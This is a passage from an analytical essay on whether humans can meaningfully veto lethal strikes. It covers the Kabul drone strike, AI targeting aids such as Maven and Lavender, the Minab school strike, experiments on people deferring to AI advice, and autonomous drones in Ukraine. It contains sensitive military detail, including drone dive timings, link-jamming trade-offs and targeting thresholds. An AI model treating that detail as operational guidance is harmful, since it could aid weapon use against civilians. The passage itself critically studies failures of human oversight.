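The Kabul strike is harder to reconstruct because the investigation report is classified. On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation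 into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US forces had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota, and they watched Ahmadi's for about eight hours. They interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing. His colleagues later said the containers held water.

Said told reporters that the video showed a child near the target about two minutes before launch. He thought people watching live could easily have missed the child unless they were looking for one. Two minutes would have been ample time to call off the strike, since the airman near Mosul called off his with about 20 seconds to go. The only publicly known doubt came too late. Officials told CNN that, seconds before the missile hit, the CIA warned of civilians in the area.

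Said found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes). The observers feared another bombing at the airport, so failing to stop an attacker would also have seemed a very serious mistake to them.

### Images, interpretations and messages

Two of the four conditions for a stop are that evidence reaches the person who could refuse and that this person recognizes what it means. A poor image or a lost message prevents the first, and a wrong interpretation prevents the second. All three problems occurred in each case, though to different degrees.

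| Case | Image | Interpretation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | No view of the aircraft; no live altitude on the large screens | An airliner taken for a fighter | False reports of a dive; little response to "possible COMAIR" |
| Uruzgan | No women visible to the screeners | Children taken for possible fighters, departure for an attack | Screeners' doubts and the lawyer's advice never reached the ground commander |
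| Kunduz | No medical emblem visible at night; inaccurate sensors early on | A vague description matched to the wrong building | Coordinates not shared in time; slow relay of the hospital's calls |
| Kabul | A child visible but easy to miss | Ordinary errands taken for a bomb plot | A warning seconds before impact |

Expectations caused many of the errors in interpretation. Relying on them can be rational, because a surprising report deserves more checking than an ordinary one. But the Uruzgan crew changed reports to fit what they expected, then treated the changed reports as further support. When the screeners once reported a weapon that the pilot had also reported, he took it as a sign that they now agreed with him. On the Vincennes, three other people backed up the petty officer's report of a dive, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently.

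At Uruzgan, the observers also found a hostile explanation for almost anything. When the men stopped to pray, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did. When they got out without rifles, the observers reasoned that they had probably left them in the vehicles. When they turned away from Khod, the observers thought they might be circling round it. An investigator asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he answered, "travelled north". More video is of little use to observers who interpret innocent behaviour as hostile.

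A better camera would probably have made the most difference at Uruzgan, where it might have shown the women before the helicopters fired. It might also have made the child in Kabul easier to see. But the crew at Uruzgan had already dismissed a correct report of children, and a sharper picture of Ahmadi's containers would not have shown what was inside them. At Kunduz, the crew could see the building's shape and the people outside it, but they also needed its name, which was in a database.

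The Vincennes had no camera that could show the airliner, and Fogarty considered visual identification the only certain way to tell a civilian aircraft from a hostile one. A fighter crew could have identified the plane by sight, but no fighter was available. Displaying the altitude on the large screens would have been an easier improvement, since the ship already had the correct figure.

### What changed afterwards

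Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow an aircraft automatically. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers. The defence secretary approved the report in August 1988, with some changes. The approval committed the Navy to study the problem with the displays, but not to fix it.

After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. He ordered more realistic training and standard terminology, and asked the Air Force for new guidance on using drones, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). McHale also wanted to ban the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found it still in use in 2013.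 Joint Forces Command, which was supposed to change the training, closed in 2011.

Sixteen people faced possible discipline over Kunduz, and the penalties included reprimands and removal from command. General John Campbell, then commander in Afghanistan, approved written procedures for using the no-strike list and a review after every strike on a building. JURIST's *US report* (2016) notes that the defence secretary ordered further preventive steps. These changes addressed the failures quite well, especially the one involving the list. But the orders that applied only to Afghanistan are no longer in force, because the commands that issued them closed when American forces left in 2021.

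Said's recommendations after the Kabul strike were meant to apply beyond that war. He called for procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing among the people involved in a strike, and a review of how they check for civilians beforehand. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a wider plan to reduce civilian harm, which included having people challenge the assumptions behind a strike. In 2025 it moved to close the offices responsible for carrying it out.

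## When software proposes the target

At Uruzgan and Kunduz, people supplied the misleading descriptions of the targets. Armed forces now get the first description of many targets from decision-support systems, which search far more data than analysts could read. Someone still has to approve each strike, so humans formally keep their veto, but it works only if the reviewer can spot the software's mistakes and will stick to a judgement that the software contradicts.

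### From data to a nomination

The best-known of these systems is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how the project grew into a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, then gives commanders options for an attack. The system draws on more than 150 data sources, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026).

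In such a system, an image-recognition program marks shapes that resemble objects in its training data, such as trucks or missile launchers, and scores each one. Other software links the detection to records about the same place, perhaps intercepted calls or an entry in a database of military sites. The system then ranks the results, drops those below a threshold score, and matches the rest with available aircraft and weapons.

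The threshold largely determines how many mistakes reach the reviewer. A program might score 100,000 adults in a city, of whom 2,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. At a loose threshold, it flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians, or 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. Civilians make up more than a third of the list, even though the program is right about 99 percent of the city's civilians. At a stricter threshold, it flags 60 percent of the fighters and 0.1 percent of the civilians. Civilians are then less than 8 percent of the list, but the list shrinks from 2,780 names to 1,298. A commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the threshold, and the reviewer may notice only that the queue is longer.

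Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Project Maven, compared its display to Google Earth in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). White dots on a map carry details such as the coordinates, what is at the spot and whether it is friend or foe. A label like that is somebody's conclusion, like the "four adult men" a commander hears about over the radio. The reviewer may not be able to tell how old the label is, or whether three reports supporting it all came from the same informant.

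Software can also alert people to things they would have overlooked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American observers had missed, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven was evidently right that there was a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men in it were fighters.

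Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The increase is a reason to doubt claims that the software made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven was the cause, since other things about the campaign could have changed at the same time.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission to test whether people stand by their own judgement. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs in turn, for 650 milliseconds each. Every photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot gave its opinion. They answered again, then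 chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot's opinion was no guide to the right answer, because it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whoever was right. Participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Before starting, they saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The instructions also warned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that withdrawing every time would not seem the safe choice.

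| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online in the US |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

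When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers about 98 percent of the time. When it disagreed, their accuracy in the second experiment was worse than a coin toss. This can happen because random advice is usually wrong when it contradicts someone who is usually right. A participant who was right 65 percent of the time and always gave in would have been right in only 35 percent of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Across all rounds, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, about half the drop seen after disagreements, because agreement changed almost nothing.

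Participants became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, after the robot randomly agreed with them. A reviewer could have the same experience all day and grow surer of both the software and themselves without learning anything about the targets.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, half of the participants sat near a life-sized humanoid and the rest saw it projected on a screen, but this had no significant effect on their decisions. In the second, participants changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain device that displayed its assessment in a text box. The findings are therefore more relevant to military software, which has no humanlike appearance.

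People were less willing to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than a judgement of "enemy". In both experiments, the odds of reversing an "enemy" identification were about 1.6 times the odds of reversing a "civilian" one. For the final choice about the missile, the ratio was more than two. This is mildly reassuring, because a veto depends on people who think they see civilians keeping to that judgement when challenged. But their reluctance only reduced the robot's influence.

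The participants were not soldiers, and they had to remember a symbol rather than look for people in real surveillance images. They could not check the symbol once it had disappeared, whereas a real reviewer can often replay the video or open another file. They also received no feedback, so they never learned that the robot was useless.

Following the robot was fairly sensible from the participants' point of view. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But someone who is right 72 percent of the time should expect a partner who is right 90 percent of the time to disagree in about four rounds out of 12, if their mistakes are independent. The robot disagreed in six, which is too small a difference to show that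 it was faulty. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people defer to a machine when they believe it is competent and they cannot check its answers, but weaker evidence that people ignore facts in front of them.

### Advice that people can check

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had either 7 or 10 seconds. They then saw advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

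People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little. The drop among the most knowledgeable is less certain than it looks because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Participants averaged just 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

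In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment.

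Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers were right about as often as during practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly one right answer in ten among the cadets and one in three among the public. Both rates are far below those in the robot experiments, probably because these participants could compare the advice with a picture and a guide. In the earlier invented example, the chance of stopping a wrongful strike was about 0.30. It would fall to about 0.27 if reviewers abandoned correct doubts at the cadets' rate, and to about 0.13 if they did so at the rate in Holbrook's first experiment.

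Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they were also much better than the civilians at identifying aircraft. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between cadets who volunteered in 2025 and civilians who answered a survey in 2022. None of the cadets had yet been commissioned or had reviewed targets all night during a war.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. This result is probably an artefact of how the rounds were counted. Only about half of the advice was correct, so a 45 percent rate would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The comparison also includes about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first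 answer. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as extensively tested. Deferring to such an adviser is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and an army that exaggerated its software's testing could unintentionally encourage the same deference.

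More accurate software may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. People are more likely to defer to automation mistakenly when it is consistently very accurate, according to an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and reviewers catch six of those errors, so four get through. An improved program is wrong about only 2 in 100, but its reviewers are less vigilant and catch only one error in five. About 1.6 errors per 100 targets now get through, which is still an improvement. But if the army then uses the program to propose 1,000 targets instead of 100, 16 errors get through instead of four.

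### A veto over the choice of crash site

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, gave some participants an explicit veto. In one scenario, a terrorist drone with a bomb is approaching a full football stadium, and shooting it down will probably kill people on the ground. One possible crash site might have an 83 percent chance of killing 34 people, and another a 48 percent chance of killing 92. Some participants chose among three sites after an expert recommended one, while others could veto the expert's choice. Everyone worked with both an AI and a human expert, and had 30 seconds for each decision. Another scenario used the same design for delivering gas masks after a factory explosion.

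Across both scenarios, the 428 participants rejected the AI's choice in 52 percent of cases on the first of four decisions, then in 55, 39 and 38 percent. Whether they took advice or held a veto made no statistically significant difference, though the result was close enough to the usual cut-off that a modest effect remains possible. The study gives more direct evidence on defaults than the small drone experiment in which software fired unless the operator objected, because both groups here responded to the same proposals.

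But the experts never gave clearly bad advice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas that divided people. Rejecting the advice therefore shows only that a participant preferred another site. Someone can decide independently whether to risk 34 lives or 92 and still fail to notice that the figure of 34 is wrong.

Tolmeijer and colleagues gave participants 30 seconds for each of eight decisions. They excluded 47 of the 475 otherwise eligible people, about one in ten, for missing a deadline. In a real system that acts unless somebody objects, missing the deadline would let the machine's choice stand, so the comparison leaves out the people for whom the default would matter most.

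Milgram's volunteers obeyed far more often when someone else worked the switch, and software might similarly make people feel less responsible. In the crash-site experiment, though, participants felt just as responsible for the deaths when their expert was an AI as when it was a human. The experiment had no group without an adviser, however, and the training reminded everyone that they were responsible for the outcome.

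Machines may also be harder to supervise than people because their failures are harder to predict. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched the start of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68 percent of the time about human pilots and 58 percent about an AI, and they didn't notice the difference in their accuracy.

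### Minutes per target

How long a reviewer can spend on a target depends on simple arithmetic:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

Two reviewers on a ten-hour shift have 1,200 minutes between them. With 100 targets, that leaves 12 minutes for each, with no breaks.

| Targets in the shift | Time for each with two reviewers | Reviewers needed for 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
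| 100 | 12 minutes | 2 |
| 500 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 12 seconds | 20 |
| 2,000 | 36 seconds | 40 |

If both reviewers have to look at every target, the time available for each target is halved. In 36 seconds, someone can read a summary and glance at a picture, but comparing the picture with last year's or asking another office what the building is now takes longer.

Reviewers could save time by rushing through the obvious cases. Screening all 2,000 targets for 20 seconds each would take about 11 of their 20 working hours, leaving time for 17 half-hour investigations. If 5 percent of the targets were wrongful, as in the earlier example, there would be 100 of them. The reviewers could investigate about one in six, even if they knew which ones to choose.

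The last column of the table also weakens the excuse that war moves too fast for careful review. Newsmax cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the US campaign against Iran settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day. Six to ten reviewers working ten-hour shifts could have spent 12 minutes on each target. Reviewing proposals that were never struck would take more time, and people who can do this work are scarce. Still, the reviewers would cost little compared with the campaign. The time spent on each target depends mostly on how many reviewers the military assigns and how many targets it chooses to attack.

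Palantir presents the saving in labour as an achievement. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked ten hours a day without a day off, each target took about four minutes on average. Sankar was promoting a product, and he was talking about planning, so other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards. A short final review can also be adequate if someone examined a fixed target carefully before the war and nothing has changed since.

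### Lavender in Gaza

The most widely repeated claim about hurried reviews concerns Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the program's identifications were wrong.

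The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of the law and of the army's own directives. The army thus confirmed that the system exists but contradicted the officers about its purpose. Officers could also have skipped the independent checks even if the army required them.

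Campaigners treat the report as established. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) links to it as evidence that military AI has contributed to serious harm to civilians. But Kahn and colleagues judge that the story of reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". Relying on later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

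If each review took 20 seconds, two reviewers working ten-hour shifts could get through 37,000 names in just over ten days. At 12 minutes each, they would need about a year. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have removed almost none of the men among them.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers approved names without looking, more time and better habits would help. If commanders had set a low threshold, an officer who applied the rules correctly would still have approved many of the same people. Both could have been true. The public evidence indicates that a program helped produce targets on a large scale, but it comes from too few people to show how long a typical review lasted.

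### The school at Minab

US Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools screen incoming data and suggest "points of interest" to analysts, but do not make targeting decisions. He would not name the tools, but people familiar with the operations named Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that was running on Maven. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

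The first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

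By their account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that US databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. For years, satellite images had shown walls around the school, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Similarly, the hospital at Kunduz was on a list that the gunship's crew could not easily check.

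Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, these staff relied on Maven for a check that nobody had promised it would perform.

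Holbrook's participants followed a wrong recommendation, while the staff at Central Command allegedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Kahn and colleagues call the second kind of mistake an error of omission and acknowledge that their design could not test for it. The robot experiments couldn't either, because the robot always gave an opinion. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about the failure that officials describe at Minab.

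AI was also only one of several reported causes. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. But time was short because the administration had ordered an overwhelming first assault. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Outdated records have also caused disasters without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that showed it in the wrong place.

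| Claim | Basis | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| US forces use AI to screen data for targeting in Iran | Central Command, on the record | Documented |
| An American missile hit the school | Missile fragments; unnamed US officials | Strong evidence |
| An outdated record led to the strike | Unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry | Detailed but unconfirmed |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | The same officials; Palantir denies fault | Alleged |
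| AI chose the school by itself | Nothing in the available reporting | Unsupported |
| Israel used Lavender in producing targets | Unnamed officers; the army calls it a database | Use documented, role disputed |
| Israeli officers reviewed targets for about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer; Kahn and colleagues doubt it | Alleged and disputed |

### Reducing deference

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation isn't enough when they are unsure and have no way to check. Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. Judging first may help somewhat, since people who saw the robot's opinion first might have done even worse, but the study had no such comparison group.

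Christen and colleagues would go further and reverse the usual roles. The person would decide using information from the software, which would make no recommendation but would object if the decision looked like a mistake. In their stadium drone example, an AI recommends crashing the drone in a park because few people are there, but a kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park that day. A person who decides first might see the children and choose somewhere else. The AI would then object and recommend the park, and the operator would have to overrule it. In the robot experiments, most people in that position gave in. The proposal makes it clearer who is responsible for the decision, but the evidence gives little reason to expect the children would be safe.

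Requiring reviewers to take a position after seeing the advice could make matters worse. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 people, 43 of them graduate students at a school for military officers, a series of images that an AI had supposedly labelled. Half had to agree or disagree with each label, while the rest only acknowledged it. Those who had to agree or disagree were afterwards more willing to leave similar decisions to the AI, although its labels were right only 48 percent of the time. The study measured willingness to delegate image cataloguing, not mistakes about targets. Still, it gives reason not to assume that adding an "agree" or "disagree" box to a targeting system, though easy to do, makes people more critical.

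Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, and showing advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They might work for targets too, but a reviewer who has 36 seconds cannot take a compulsory two-minute pause.

A recorded first judgement would be more useful if the reviewer could not quietly withdraw it. Any disagreement with the software could go to a third person, who would look at the original evidence without knowing which judgement was the software's. If reviewers disagreed with 10 percent of proposals and each referral took half an hour, 100 targets would require five hours of extra work. Two reviewers could fit that into their shift by spending 9 minutes on each target instead of 12. With 2,000 targets, the referrals alone would take 100 hours, five times the two reviewers'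 combined working day.

Software could identify some of the reasons not to strike. Computers are good at tedious checks, such as comparing coordinates with a no-strike list or flagging a site that nobody has re-examined for five years, and either check could have helped at Kunduz or Minab. Since the school strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and they have found some anomalies, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. They are worth having, but reviewers may again treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike.

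Commanders can find out whether reviewers catch errors by testing them on the job. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A targeting centre could likewise add a few proposals it knows are wrong, such as a clinic with an outdated label, and, long before a weapon is involved, remove any that reviewers approve. Without a test like this, commanders can't tell whether a 98 percent approval rate means that the software is accurate or that reviewers are approving its proposals without checking them.

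## Weapons that choose their own targets

The officers who review Maven's proposals accept or reject a particular building or vehicle. But when a weapon finds its own target after launch, the people who launched it may never consider that target. They use their judgement to set the weapon's limits beforehand, and after launch they can only call it off, if the weapon is built to allow that.

### Limits set before launch

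According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, users can still restrict the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Enemark (2025) points out in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that programmers can build some of these limits into the weapon.

Restricting a weapon to a narrow type of target can make its strikes much more predictable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes the Harpy among weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives on it. Few civilian objects give off the signal of an air-defence radar, so the person who launches a Harpy can be fairly confident about what it will hit.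 They could be much less confident about a weapon restricted to military trucks, because civilians drive similar trucks.

With a weak target type, the choice of area matters a great deal. Suppose a drone attacks the first vehicle that its software accepts as a military truck. Each hour, m military trucks pass and the software accepts a share d of them. In the same hour, c civilian trucks pass and the software wrongly accepts a share f. The chance that the drone attacks a civilian is

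cf ÷ (cf + md)

Suppose 2 military and 40 civilian trucks use a road each hour, and the software attacks 80 percent of the military trucks (d = 0.8) and 2 percent of the civilian ones (f = 0.02). One in three of its attacks would be on a civilian truck. With the same military traffic but only 2 civilian trucks an hour, the share would be about 2.4 percent.

The formula doesn't include duration, so a shorter flight makes the drone less likely to attack anything but doesn't change the odds that its victim is a civilian, as long as the traffic stays the same. Time limits are useful because traffic changes. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of families leaving the city by six, and the commander's information about the road becomes more outdated the longer the drone flies.

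Limits like these work as a veto over categories of attack. A ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital protects everyone there, including people an operator would have missed, but it does not protect a farmer on an open road whose truck the software misclassifies as military.

### A loitering drone from launch to impact

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, shows how long a person can keep a veto over a single strike. Euromaidan Press reports that crews send it along roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front, and cites an estimated price of $5,000 to $12,000. The analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's Azov unit had extended the drone's range and made it harder to jam by adding a Starlink satellite terminal. Commanders told the journalist Serhii Okunev that the Hornet had increased successful strikes tenfold in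 some areas.

In an invented example, a drone flies 120 kilometres at 30 metres per second, which takes 67 minutes. It finds a truck and dives 1,000 metres towards it at 50 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice a change and react, sending the picture and the command takes 1 second, and the drone takes 2 seconds to swerve clear. Anything that should stop the attack must therefore appear at least 6 seconds before impact.

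| Stage | What a person can do | What ends the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the target type, area, time limit and response to a lost link | Launch, if the settings can't change in flight |
| Flight and search, about 67 minutes | Recall the drone or send it elsewhere | A lost link |
| Choice of the truck | Pick it, or reject the software's choice | A lost link, or software that doesn't ask |
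| Dive, 20 to 6 seconds before impact | Steer away | A lost link |
| Last 6 seconds | Nothing useful | Too little time |

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make the Hornet's antenna lose its satellite link. UNIAN relayed the interview in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. If the link breaks as the dive begins, the operator can act only on a reason to abort that appears at least 24 seconds before impact, instead of 6. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in those 18 seconds.

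Even a perfect link may not help the operator much in the final dive. If the camera has 1,280 pixels across a 40-degree view, a person half a metre wide is only three pixels wide at 300 metres, the last point at which an abort would work. The same person is five pixels wide at about 176 metres, when it is too late to abort. A zoom lens would help if the operator looks closely before the dive.

Somebody also has to decide in advance what the drone does when the link fails. If it crashes harmlessly, a lost link has the same effect as a veto, but the enemy can then stop attacks by jamming the link. If it carries on, the attack can continue despite jamming, but the operator can't call it off while the link is down. Armies under heavy jamming have an obvious reason to let the drone carry on.

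Enemark considers putting the supervisor nearby instead. In "loyal wingman" projects, a fighter pilot would oversee as many as five armed drones. A short radio link is harder to jam and avoids the delay of a few seconds that satellite control across continents can add. But the pilot would also be flying a jet in combat, so they could easily use the extra seconds for other tasks.

### Following a target and choosing one

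Many Ukrainian drones now finish an attack without a link to their operator. Usually, the operator marks a target on the video, and guidance software keeps it in view and steers towards it even if jamming cuts the connection. Zhluktenko calls this target lock. A soldier from Ukraine's 58th brigade who had hit a tank this way said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that his unit could not have done it without the extra guidance.

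Target lock takes away the last seconds of the veto, but a person has still looked at that tank and decided to attack it. Software that chooses the target takes away that decision too. Some drones can choose their own targets, according to experts who spoke to the Ukrainian agency UNN in September 2026. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for its target independently. The article also describes drones that use a stored database of images of tanks and other vehicles to carry out their task. But it includes the view that AI can't yet decide which vehicle to hunt.

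Sources disagree about the Hornet too. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet's guidance lets it independently select its target. Zhluktenko presents the drone as an example of target lock and says every system now on the battlefield keeps a person in the loop to a significant degree. Both could be right if the drone has more than one mode, or if "select" means picking one truck from a convoy that a person has already chosen.

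Small differences in wording conceal whether a drone chooses its own target or follows one already selected. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and guides itself to impact. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* says the drone identifies the *selected* target, which would make it a follower.

| Account | Who picks the object | What happens without a link |
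|---|---|---|
| Target lock, as Zhluktenko describes it | The operator | The drone keeps following the object |
| Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, by its own account | People chose the bases and routes; software detected the targets | The drone follows its route and the warhead activates on detection |
| LITAVR, as the defence ministry describes it | Unclear | The drone guides itself to impact |
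| Area search, as experts told UNN | Software, within an area that a person chose | The drone searches and attacks |

The airfield raid is the most specific of these accounts of software detecting its own targets. It was also an easy case for limits set in advance, because bombers parked at a military base look distinctive and don't move.

An intermediate arrangement may also be spreading. An interviewee told Martyshchenko and Kuzakov of Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the operator has seen anything. The operator may still make the choice, but starts from a target the AI has already marked.

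There is less evidence about Russia. A military expert told UNN that Russian drones with AI work on similar principles. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, judged that Russian systems still relied mainly on human operators, despite claims of full autonomy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators of Patriot, an American air-defence system, can veto its automatic fire but have very little time to do so. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where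 there are many friendly aircraft.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March 2003. As it descended, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew fired in self-defence.

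The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they lacked the evidence that could have made them wait. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

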